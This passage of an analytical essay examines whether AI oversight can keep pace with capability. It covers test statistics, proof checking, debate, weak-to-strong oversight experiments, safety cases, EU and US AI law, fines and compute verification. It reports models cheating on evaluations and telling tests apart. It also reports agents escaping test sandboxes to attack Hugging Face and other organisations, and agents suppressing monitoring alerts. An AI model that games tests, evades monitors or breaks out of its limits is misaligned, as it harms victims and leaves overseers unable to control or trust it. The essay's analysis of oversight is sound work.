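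The acceptable failure rate is much lower for catastrophes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, point out that American regulators want the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone would take 30,000 years of reactor operation without core damage. Reactors worldwide have accumulated roughly 20,000 years, and several cores have melted. Regulators therefore also rely on calculation. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, and how those failures would have to combine to damage the core. Nobody can yet calculate a frontier model's failure rate from its parts in this way.

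The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another. A tester learns little more from a million variations on one question than from the question itself. Users find new uses for a model after its release, and a more capable model makes possible situations that no tester thought of. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November which found that recent models can increasingly distinguish alignment tests from capability tests. This weakens the assumption further.

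### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Many proposed rules apply to models above a capability threshold, so someone has to measure what a model can do. Until recently, this was easier than measuring its intentions. But benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the top, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that models now reach that point quickly because they improve so fast.

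METR responded in November by adding harder tasks. It had measured the difficulty of its original tasks by how long human testers took to finish them. According to Newsroom America, METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer. Timing people on such tasks is expensive, because timing an expert once on a month-long task costs a month's pay. Difficulty ratings at the top of the scale therefore rely more on estimates, and models are now reaching that range.

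METR also added open-ended tasks, which need human judges. On evaluation design, its staff found none of the models' work useful, but METR still rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It is hard to measure a trend from such ratings, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

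Some models also break the rules of the tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted the runs with cheating. Counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. A statute that sets a threshold would have to specify how to count these runs.

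Measurements can overestimate or underestimate what an AI system can do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index behind its finding about Anthropic covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Overestimates matter to an investor who wants to know how soon AI will replace researchers, but a safety regulator should worry more about underestimates. A model that passes a test has shown it can do the task, but one that fails may only have needed better instructions or tools.

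*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that evaluators are running out of tasks hard enough to show that a model is below a threshold, and that each new set costs more than the last. In 2024, many academics were shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, had cost around $100,000 to make. Anthropic once asked its own researchers whether Claude could fully automate the work of an entry-level colleague. They said no, and may well have been right, but METR considered informal polls of Anthropic's staff about how much AI sped up their work to be very weak evidence. A threshold based on such a poll would be hard to defend in court.

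### Checking a proof that nobody could have found

The best argument that a weaker checker can verify a stronger system is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. For large enough numbers, no computer today could find the factors in a human lifetime, but a phone could check them instantly.

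Lean, the language in which computers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, does something similar for mathematics:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. A mathematician or an AI supplies a proof, which Lean expands into a long series of elementary steps.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules.
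4. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

The kernel can check a proof without mathematical insight, no matter who wrote the proof or why. Even a dishonest genius can't get a false theorem past it if the kernel has no bugs and the basic assumptions are consistent. Programmers have written several kernels independently, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. The kernel is also short enough for experts to read, unlike the Riemann proof.

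Proof checking is a counterexample to the claim that every assurance about a superintelligence is empty. If a company promised that every theorem its superintelligence delivered would be true, people could enforce the promise by ignoring any theorem without a proof that passes a proof checker's kernel. They wouldn't need to know the system's aims, and the method would work equally well if the system became a thousand times more capable. The kernel only has to check each proof it is given, so the method isn't ruled out by the proof that no program can judge every other program.

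The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Lean, for example, defines subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2, and so on) so that 3 − 5 equals 0. The equation (n − 1) + 1 = n is therefore false when n is 0, even though it looks true for every n, because the left side equals 1. A theorem that every system meeting certain conditions is safe can also be true but worthless, because it holds even if no system could ever meet those conditions.

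For the Riemann hypothesis, this is a small problem. Mathlib, a large public library of mathematics in Lean, has contained a formal statement of the hypothesis for years. The statement is a few lines long, though it relies on definitions elsewhere in the library, and many mathematicians have read it. The problem is larger when an AI writes both the proof and the statement, particularly in a field with few human experts.

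In software, work that passes a formal test can still fall well short of what people want. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix faults in real programs, uses automatic tests to decide whether each fix works. METR found in March 2026 that the programs' maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. The tests checked only some of what the maintainers cared about.

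### Proofs about the world

David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others tried to extend this kind of checking to AI safety in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their programme has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect things outside it. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, and people can audit that proof. The proof may give a probability instead of a certainty, for instance that harm will occur less than once in a million years.

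This might work for some jobs. An AI that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid has to keep the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz (60 in America). Engineers have good equations for how power stations, cables and batteries behave, and "between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz" is a clear specification. They could let an AI far better at the job than they are propose the control plan, without having to prove anything about the AI itself. They would accept the plan only if it came with a proof that the frequency would stay in that range.

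Safety is harder to verify for a general assistant, because "safe in the world" has no agreed formal statement. An AI that helps run a hospital, for example, could not follow even the apparently simple rule that nobody may die as a result of what it does, since some treatments save most patients and kill a few. The rule could instead require that no more people die than would have died without the AI, but the verifier would then have to know the hospital's whole future without it. This second rule would also permit the AI to do terrible things that leave people alive.

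Andrew Dickson made the main criticism of the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof applies to a model of the world, and it applies to the world itself only if the model is accurate. For example, nobody has a model of the human body accurate enough to prove which new molecules would harm it, and Dickson doubts that anyone will soon. Even a perfect model would need accurate data on starting conditions, which nobody can collect in biology or politics.

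Supporters of the programme have reasonable answers to part of this. A specification doesn't have to capture everything people value if it keeps the AI well away from the worst outcomes. A world model can also include unlikely possibilities as a precaution. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with the modelling, under human review.

These answers work best for a system whose actions have limited effects. A superintelligence might discover an effect that isn't in the world model, such as an unknown chemical reaction, and a plan that used it could pass the verifier without any error in the proof. If an AI wrote most of the world model, the people reviewing it would also face the original problem, because they might not understand it well enough to judge it. Formal proof therefore seems more promising for particular components, including the software and chips used to confine an AI, than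 for guaranteeing that a superintelligence will be safe in general.

### Debate before a weaker judge

For questions that can't be put into formal language, a judge could have two AI systems argue against each other, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). One system defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a person who knows less than either decides which one won. The proposal relies on the hope that defending a lie is harder than refuting one.

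Chess offers a simple example of the mathematics behind it. Suppose an AI says that White can force a win within 40 moves, counting both sides' moves. If each position offers about 30 moves, a beginner can't check this by examining every possible game, because there are around 30⁴⁰, or 10⁵⁹, of them. But the beginner can let one AI play White and another play Black, follow the game for up to 40 moves, and see whether it ends in checkmate for White. If the claim is true, White can win whatever Black tries, and if it is false, Black has a way to prevent the win, which a good opponent will find.

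Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding the factors of 8,051. A fast but limited judge who listens to one untrusted adviser can get reliable answers to problems in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can get reliable answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

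In practice, a dishonest debater may present a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge why. Theorists call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites two theoretical papers by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The 2024 paper gives guarantees for a form of debate in which the honest side needs only a modest amount of computation, and the 2025 paper works out conditions under which a debate stays reliable despite obfuscated arguments. It remains unclear whether questions about an AI's safety meet those conditions.

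The comparison with chess also fails because a beginner can recognise checkmate, but a debate about whether a plan would harm people may depend on a forecast or a value judgement that the judge can't settle.

The early experiments were encouraging. In the original paper, a simple image classifier had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people argued about stories that the judge hadn't read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), language models debated in a similar task.

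| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Image classifier | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | People | 74% (one adviser, sometimes arguing for a wrong answer) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | People | 60% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |

All of these are now old, and their relevance to superintelligence is limited because the debaters knew more only in the sense that they could see something the judge couldn't, which they could quote or point to. A superintelligence would also reason better than its judge, and quoting evidence can't make up for that difference. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested both situations. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On mathematics, logic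 and other tasks where the judge was simply a weaker model, the results were mixed, and debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested an even simpler method, in which people questioned an unreliable chatbot before answering difficult questions. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without it. But this chatbot made mistakes that an attentive person could spot. If people add something only because they know things the model doesn't, the benefit of their help should shrink as models improve.

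Human judges also tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, the problem that *Confirmation bias* (2025) is named after. The paper points out that if a weaker system can judge a stronger one accurately, its feedback could also make the stronger one considerably better. Companies would therefore have a commercial reason to build a reliable checker. They would probably also use it in training, which would widen the gap between the checker and the system it checks.

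### How success changes with the gap

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well a weaker system can oversee a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, then estimated how each side's results depended on its general ability. They measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players with equal ratings each win half the time and a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven.

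In Mafia, a party game, the overseers try to identify a hidden opponent. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Backdoor Code, it inspects a program for a hidden fault, and in Wargames it tries to contain an AI in a role-played crisis. The table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the first trusted overseer's. That overseer may use intermediate models as further overseers.

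| Game | Who gained more from greater general ability | Overseer's success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

In every game, overseers' success rate fell further against stronger opponents. It was highest in Debate, at 51.7%, but this is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin between the two sides would be right half the time. In Wargames, more capable opponents played hardly any better, so the low success rate there seems to reflect how hard the game was for overseers from the start more than the gap in ability.

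Engels and colleagues also modelled a staged approach, in which each approved model helps to check the next. The approach works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Dividing the capability gap into more steps makes each step easier but adds opportunities to fail.

In an invented example, the final system is 500 points above the first overseer, and both sides gain equally from general ability. The table applies their formula to a game that slightly favours the overseer and one that strongly favours it. Against an equally able opponent, the overseer wins 76% of the time in the first game and 99.9% in the second.

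| Steps in the chain | Success if overseers beat equals 76% of the time | Success if they beat equals 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 18% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 14% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 3% | 98.7% |

Smaller steps help only a little in the first game. The overseer still loses almost a quarter of the time at each step, however small, so a chain of ten steps is much more likely to fail than a single step. In the second game, the chain works well with any of these numbers of steps because the overseer starts with a large advantage. Advancing in stages therefore requires a method of checking that strongly favours the checker, which a legal limit on step size won't provide. Even then, a success rate of 99.2% leaves about a one in 125 chance that the chain fails, which would be a reckless risk to take with control of the world.

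These numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, their general ratings came from people's votes on chatbots, and role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The relationship between ability and success might also change at ability levels no current model has reached. But the study gives optimists something to aim for, because it shows that the design of the checking task matters as much as the gap in ability. Proof checking is the extreme case, because extra ability gives the opponent almost no advantage against a sound kernel.

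### When "it isn't able to" stops being true

Developers have begun to combine evidence in safety cases because no single test or proof will establish that a frontier model is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the idea comes from safety-critical industries. Britain, for example, required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people.

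Whether a safety case still holds as the capability gap grows depends on the kind of argument it makes. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe.

Inability is by far the easiest of these to check. Nobody had to know what GPT-3.5 was aiming at, because it couldn't have done much harm even with the worst aims. But the argument stops working once models become capable enough. Any new model may be the first for which it fails, and because of the measurement problems above, the developer may not notice.

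Assurances that rest on AI systems being too weak to cause serious harm have already begun to fail. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 developers had added safeguards to some models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help someone make a weapon. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly could have started a small operation of their own without people's knowledge.

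Safety arguments based on outside controls last longer, but they also depend on the gap in ability between the checker and the system, since a barrier that contains one model may not contain its successor. People would need to check AI advisers before relying on them, as with the AI evaluators Kolt suggested. For a superintelligence with wide access to the world, the safety case would therefore rest mostly on whether people can trust the system itself.

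OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, a week after it had stopped training its most capable models. It wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case eventually, but called that "an aspirational north star". It doubted that the cases could be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody had planned for.

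The admission is candid, and the post is right to call for evidence during training as well as before release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that, under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set limits beyond which training must stop. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions and use a monitor that can pause a run automatically. An inspector could check most of these without understanding the model. But the guidelines covered only this stage of training, not the use of models inside the company or by the public.

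OpenAI filled part of that gap in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. During training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. As more people get access to a model, isolation protects them less, so safety depends more on the claim that the model is aligned, which is the hardest claim to support.

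The company uses several layers of protection so that no single failure is fatal. If three layers each fail once in 100 times, and their failures are independent, all three fail together only once in a million. A tester could support the figure for each layer with 300 trials without a failure, instead of the three million needed to show the combined rate directly. But if one situation in 1,000 defeats all three layers for the same reason, the combined failure rate is at least one in 1,000, and a few hundred trials of each layer would probably miss this. Engineers already look for shared causes, such as a power cut, in ordinary machines, but a very capable AI could itself be the shared cause.

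A safety case can also fail because its writers already believe the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that it was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The engineers who assessed it understood aircraft far better than anyone understands a frontier model, and the aircraft could not try to mislead them.

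The Nimrod safety case was approved because too few people with the power to reject it read it sceptically. OpenAI writes the safety case for its models, and its judgements "may be reviewed" with its own Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An outside authority could reject a weak case without being able to write a better one, since it only has to find a step that doesn't follow. It would need the right to see the whole argument and the power to keep the model switched off until someone repaired the argument.

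## Whether governments can detect a breach and stop it in time

By December 2026, the European Union had come closest to giving an authority both the right to see a developer's evidence and the power to act on it. Under its AI Act, officials can demand documents, examine a model and ask for its removal from the market. These powers took effect for general-purpose models on 2 August. American state laws require less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents. Illinois also has a law, SB 315.

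### What the laws let officials do

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models and critical incidents | Broadly the same as California's |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
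| Who checks | The AI Office, with outside experts if it wants them | No inspectors; the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Stop power | Can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None |
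| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Requests for information, no formal proceedings | The state's suit against OpenAI relies on other laws | None, since the duties begin on 1 January 2027 |

The European duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that a failure could affect the whole Union. *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to "assess and mitigate" such risks, which is a loose standard. A developer can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice. Otherwise, it has to convince the Commission that its own method is adequate.

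If officials suspect a breach, they can act in four steps:

1. The Commission asks for documents and sets a deadline, under the European Commission's *Article 91*.
2. If the answers aren't good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*.
3. The Commission can ask the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*.
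4. The Commission can impose a fine, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In the third step, under the legal text, the Commission "may request" a model's withdrawal from the European market. A company that refuses faces a fine under the same 3% ceiling as for any other breach. This is weaker than the power to keep models off the market that Stan (2026) describes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

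It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers testing, the activity that has caused the most trouble. The Act exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, and the 2026 break-ins happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing out of the law's reach. There are reasonable arguments that it does not. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The exemption would also be harder to claim for one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, because that model was already public (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

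EU rules partly cover models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the company needs the model to provide a product to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that writes the code for a company's chatbot might meet that test. A model used only to research its successor might not, although this is the use that most worries supporters of staged development.

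SB 53 has a different gap, which could let a company argue that it had no duty under the law to report what happened at Hugging Face, one of the most alarming AI accidents so far. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

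### What three per cent of turnover deters

Under Becker's condition, a penalty deters a breach only if the gain from it is less than p × F, the probability of being fined multiplied by the size of the fine. This can be used to estimate how strongly the European fine deters. For example, if a company has a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the largest fine is 3% of that, or $600 million, which is about 11 days of turnover.

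| Probability of paying the maximum fine | Expected penalty | The same amount in sales |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $600 million | 11 days |
| 50% | $300 million | 5.5 days |
| 20% | $120 million | 2.2 days |
| 5% | $30 million | 13 hours |

If a company has a 20% chance of paying the maximum penalty, a breach is profitable when it gains the company more than 2.2 days of sales. Reaching the market a month before a rival could easily be worth more than that. Even a company certain to pay the maximum would profit from a breach that gained it two weeks of sales.

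The penalty is even weaker for fast-growing developers, because the maximum fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If the company's sales tripled to $60 billion, the maximum fine would still be $600 million, or 1% of current sales.

Withdrawing all its models from Europe would cost the company much more. If a quarter of the $20 billion came from Europe, it would lose $5 billion a year. If it ignored a request to withdraw, it would risk a $600 million fine, which its European revenue would cover within seven weeks at that rate. The Commission could presumably fine it again, and few large companies openly defy a government whose market they want to stay in. But the law relies more on that reluctance than on the size of the fine.

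California's penalties are far smaller. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which the same company earns in 26 minutes. The law may still have an effect, since it bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. A company proven to have lied could also pay far more in other lawsuits than in the state's fine.

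### How the break-ins of 2026 came to light

A fine deters nobody if the authorities never hear of the breach, so how reliably breaches have been detected matters more than the size of the maximum fine. The Hugging Face case is the best documented. The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Fortune's coverage of it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
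|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| September | California opens a formal investigation and subpoenas OpenAI |
| October | The European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for information |
| 6 November | The Commission sends both companies more questions |
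| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The victim publicly disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered this a week after the attack ended, even though the agents were running in its own research environment. California alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI had assured the public that its tests had strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

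Attribution worked better than detection, because OpenAI investigated and admitted responsibility. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack on its own, but a developer that wanted to avoid blame could have made that far harder.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests going back to April, so the public did not learn of at least one intrusion for about three months. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. His office also describes attacks on government databases that hold sensitive health information. No court has tested these allegations.

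European officials don't know how many AI incidents there have been, and the Commission learned of some from the press. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters in Lisbon that companies had filed the required reports but that her officials still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said this was because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

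That admission matters because a duty to report an incident works only if the company has noticed it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that in October OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. A company whose agents can do that may file every report the law requires and still leave out the worst incidents because it never detected them.

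Regulators could at least estimate how much they are missing by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. They would need two lists of incidents, one from developers and one from victims. If developers found a incidents, victims found b, and m appear on both lists, the total is roughly

N = a × b / m.

Officials could estimate how many incidents go unreported by comparing developers' reports with victims' reports. Suppose developers report 60 incidents and victims report 40. If 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80. The lists contain 70 different incidents, so both groups missed about ten. If only ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 240, and both groups missed about 150. The method assumes that the two groups find incidents independently. Agents that are good at hiding would evade both, so the true number would be higher. Even a rough estimate would give officials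 more information than they have now, but no law yet requires victims to report to the authority that supervises the developers.

By early December, no authority had imposed a penalty for the Hugging Face attack. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission could then take months to reach a decision. The proceedings might also cause friction with the United States, where Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

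California moved faster, but still took 18 weeks after the attack ended to sue. Recent estimates suggest that the length of task models can complete doubles about every four months, so it would have doubled about once in that time. The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices in question. The suit relies on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, a general law that four nonprofits had cited against the AI companies a few days earlier.

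*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. It says it has published technical and independent reports and will keep working with the attorney general. If the complaint is right, California obtained less information from OpenAI by subpoena than METR obtained from Anthropic by agreement.

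California sued OpenAI despite having a financial reason not to. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026. About half of this was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The suit is decent evidence that a government will act against a company it profits from, at least after a public accident.

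### What an inspector can check without understanding the model

Governments would depend less on companies' honesty if they could verify some facts for themselves. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three European think tanks, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including how much computing a company has used.

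Computing is a good place to start because it requires physical equipment. The number of operations in a training run is

C = N × r × u × t

where N is the number of chips, r is the operations each chip can do per second, u is the fraction of that speed the company achieves, and t is the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. An inspector who counts 1,000 of them in a building knows that they can't do more than 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, even if they never stop and never waste a cycle. That is below 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The inspector can be sure of this without reading any code.

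At a more realistic 40% of full speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,200 such chips for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 4.5 megawatts, which an operator could hide at an ordinary industrial site. The largest projects are the easiest to find. A run 100 times larger would draw 450 megawatts over the same period, and an electricity company would certainly know about that.

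Counting chips gives only an upper limit on how much training took place, because the same chips can also serve customers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to find out what the chips actually did. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. The scheme covers development and deployment on thousands of high-end chips and is meant to protect companies' secrets. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested, and that the system would need safeguards against abuse by whoever controls it.

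Some of the tools governments would need to detect a breach already exist. Recent Nvidia chips can produce a signed report on their own hardware and firmware, a feature called attestation, which customers already use to protect data in rented data centres. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had also built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments use such location features, along with records of shipments and stocks, to stop chips from reaching terrorists and hostile states.

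These features work well for a company that wants to prove its honesty, but they're weaker against an owner who wants to cheat. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail defeated similar protections on server processors using physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment. A government has physical access to every chip on its territory and can spend far more. An international inspectorate would need tamper-proof casings, surprise visits, or both.

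Cryptography can settle the narrower question of which model produced a given output. In the strongest version, the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which can't be changed later unnoticed. It then supplies a mathematical proof with each answer that a model with that fingerprint produced it. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the weights. A regulator that had approved one model could use this to check that the company hadn't substituted another.

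Proving cryptographically how a model was run takes much longer than running it. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proof times of up to 15 minutes for a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proofs were under 200 kilobytes. The run itself would ordinarily take seconds or less. Frontier models are probably many times larger than the one tested, so a popular service could not attach such a proof to every answer.

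Repeating a sample of the work takes much less computing. The developer records the random numbers the model used, and an inspector runs the same request on a trusted copy and compares the answers. Machines round numbers slightly differently, but the method in *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) allows for this. It could reliably detect, within about 300 tokens, that a provider had substituted a cruder, compressed version of the model. But the inspector needs a copy of the model, which the developer will only hand over in a very secure place.

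An inspector needs to check only a small sample of requests. By the rule of three, if 1% of requests secretly went to a different model, 300 random checks would catch at least one of them 95% of the time. Unlike safety testing, this check doesn't become less reliable as models become more capable, because the inspector only compares two outputs and doesn't have to decide whether either is wise or safe.

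Cryptographic checks cover only the chips an inspector knows about. A company could pass every check at its declared data centre and train a forbidden model in an undeclared one, so the checks have to be combined with chip counts and whistleblowers. Together, these measures could make a compute limit, a waiting period or a ban on using an unapproved model fairly enforceable, if governments build the system and companies let inspectors in. They would do little to show that an approved model was safe.

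### How a compute threshold wears away

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations, which slowly undermines any rule based on computing. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, which is an improvement of nearly three times a year. If efficiency improves k times a year, then after t years a developer can match what once took 10²⁵ operations with only

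10²⁵ / kᵗ.

The table shows this for threefold and sixfold yearly improvements, along with the number of H100 chips that could do the work in 90 days at 40% of full speed.

| Years later | Operations at 3× a year | Chips | Operations at 6× a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 540 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 90 |
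| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 120 | 4.6 × 10²² | 15 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²² | 13 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | fewer than 1 |

The European threshold dates from 2023. At the faster rate, someone could now match a 2023 model trained at that threshold with 15 old chips. This makes the limit Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, eight of the best chips of 2024, seem less extreme. A limit meant to last for years has to start very low or keep falling.

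At the faster rate, such a model would also fall outside the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. If the operations needed to train a model fall sixfold a year, a model at the systemic-risk threshold today could be trained with 10²³ operations in 2.6 years. If they fall threefold a year, that would take 4.2 years.

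Politicians have mostly complained about the opposite problem, that even unremarkable models exceed the threshold as companies spend more on training. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to do so. France and Germany have pushed to raise the threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also support revising it and giving developers a way to show that their models aren't dangerous.

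Critics who say a fixed threshold covers too many models and critics who say it covers too few can both be right. Over time, it covers more models that are ordinary by current standards and misses more that would have seemed dangerous when legislators chose it. Raising the threshold reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

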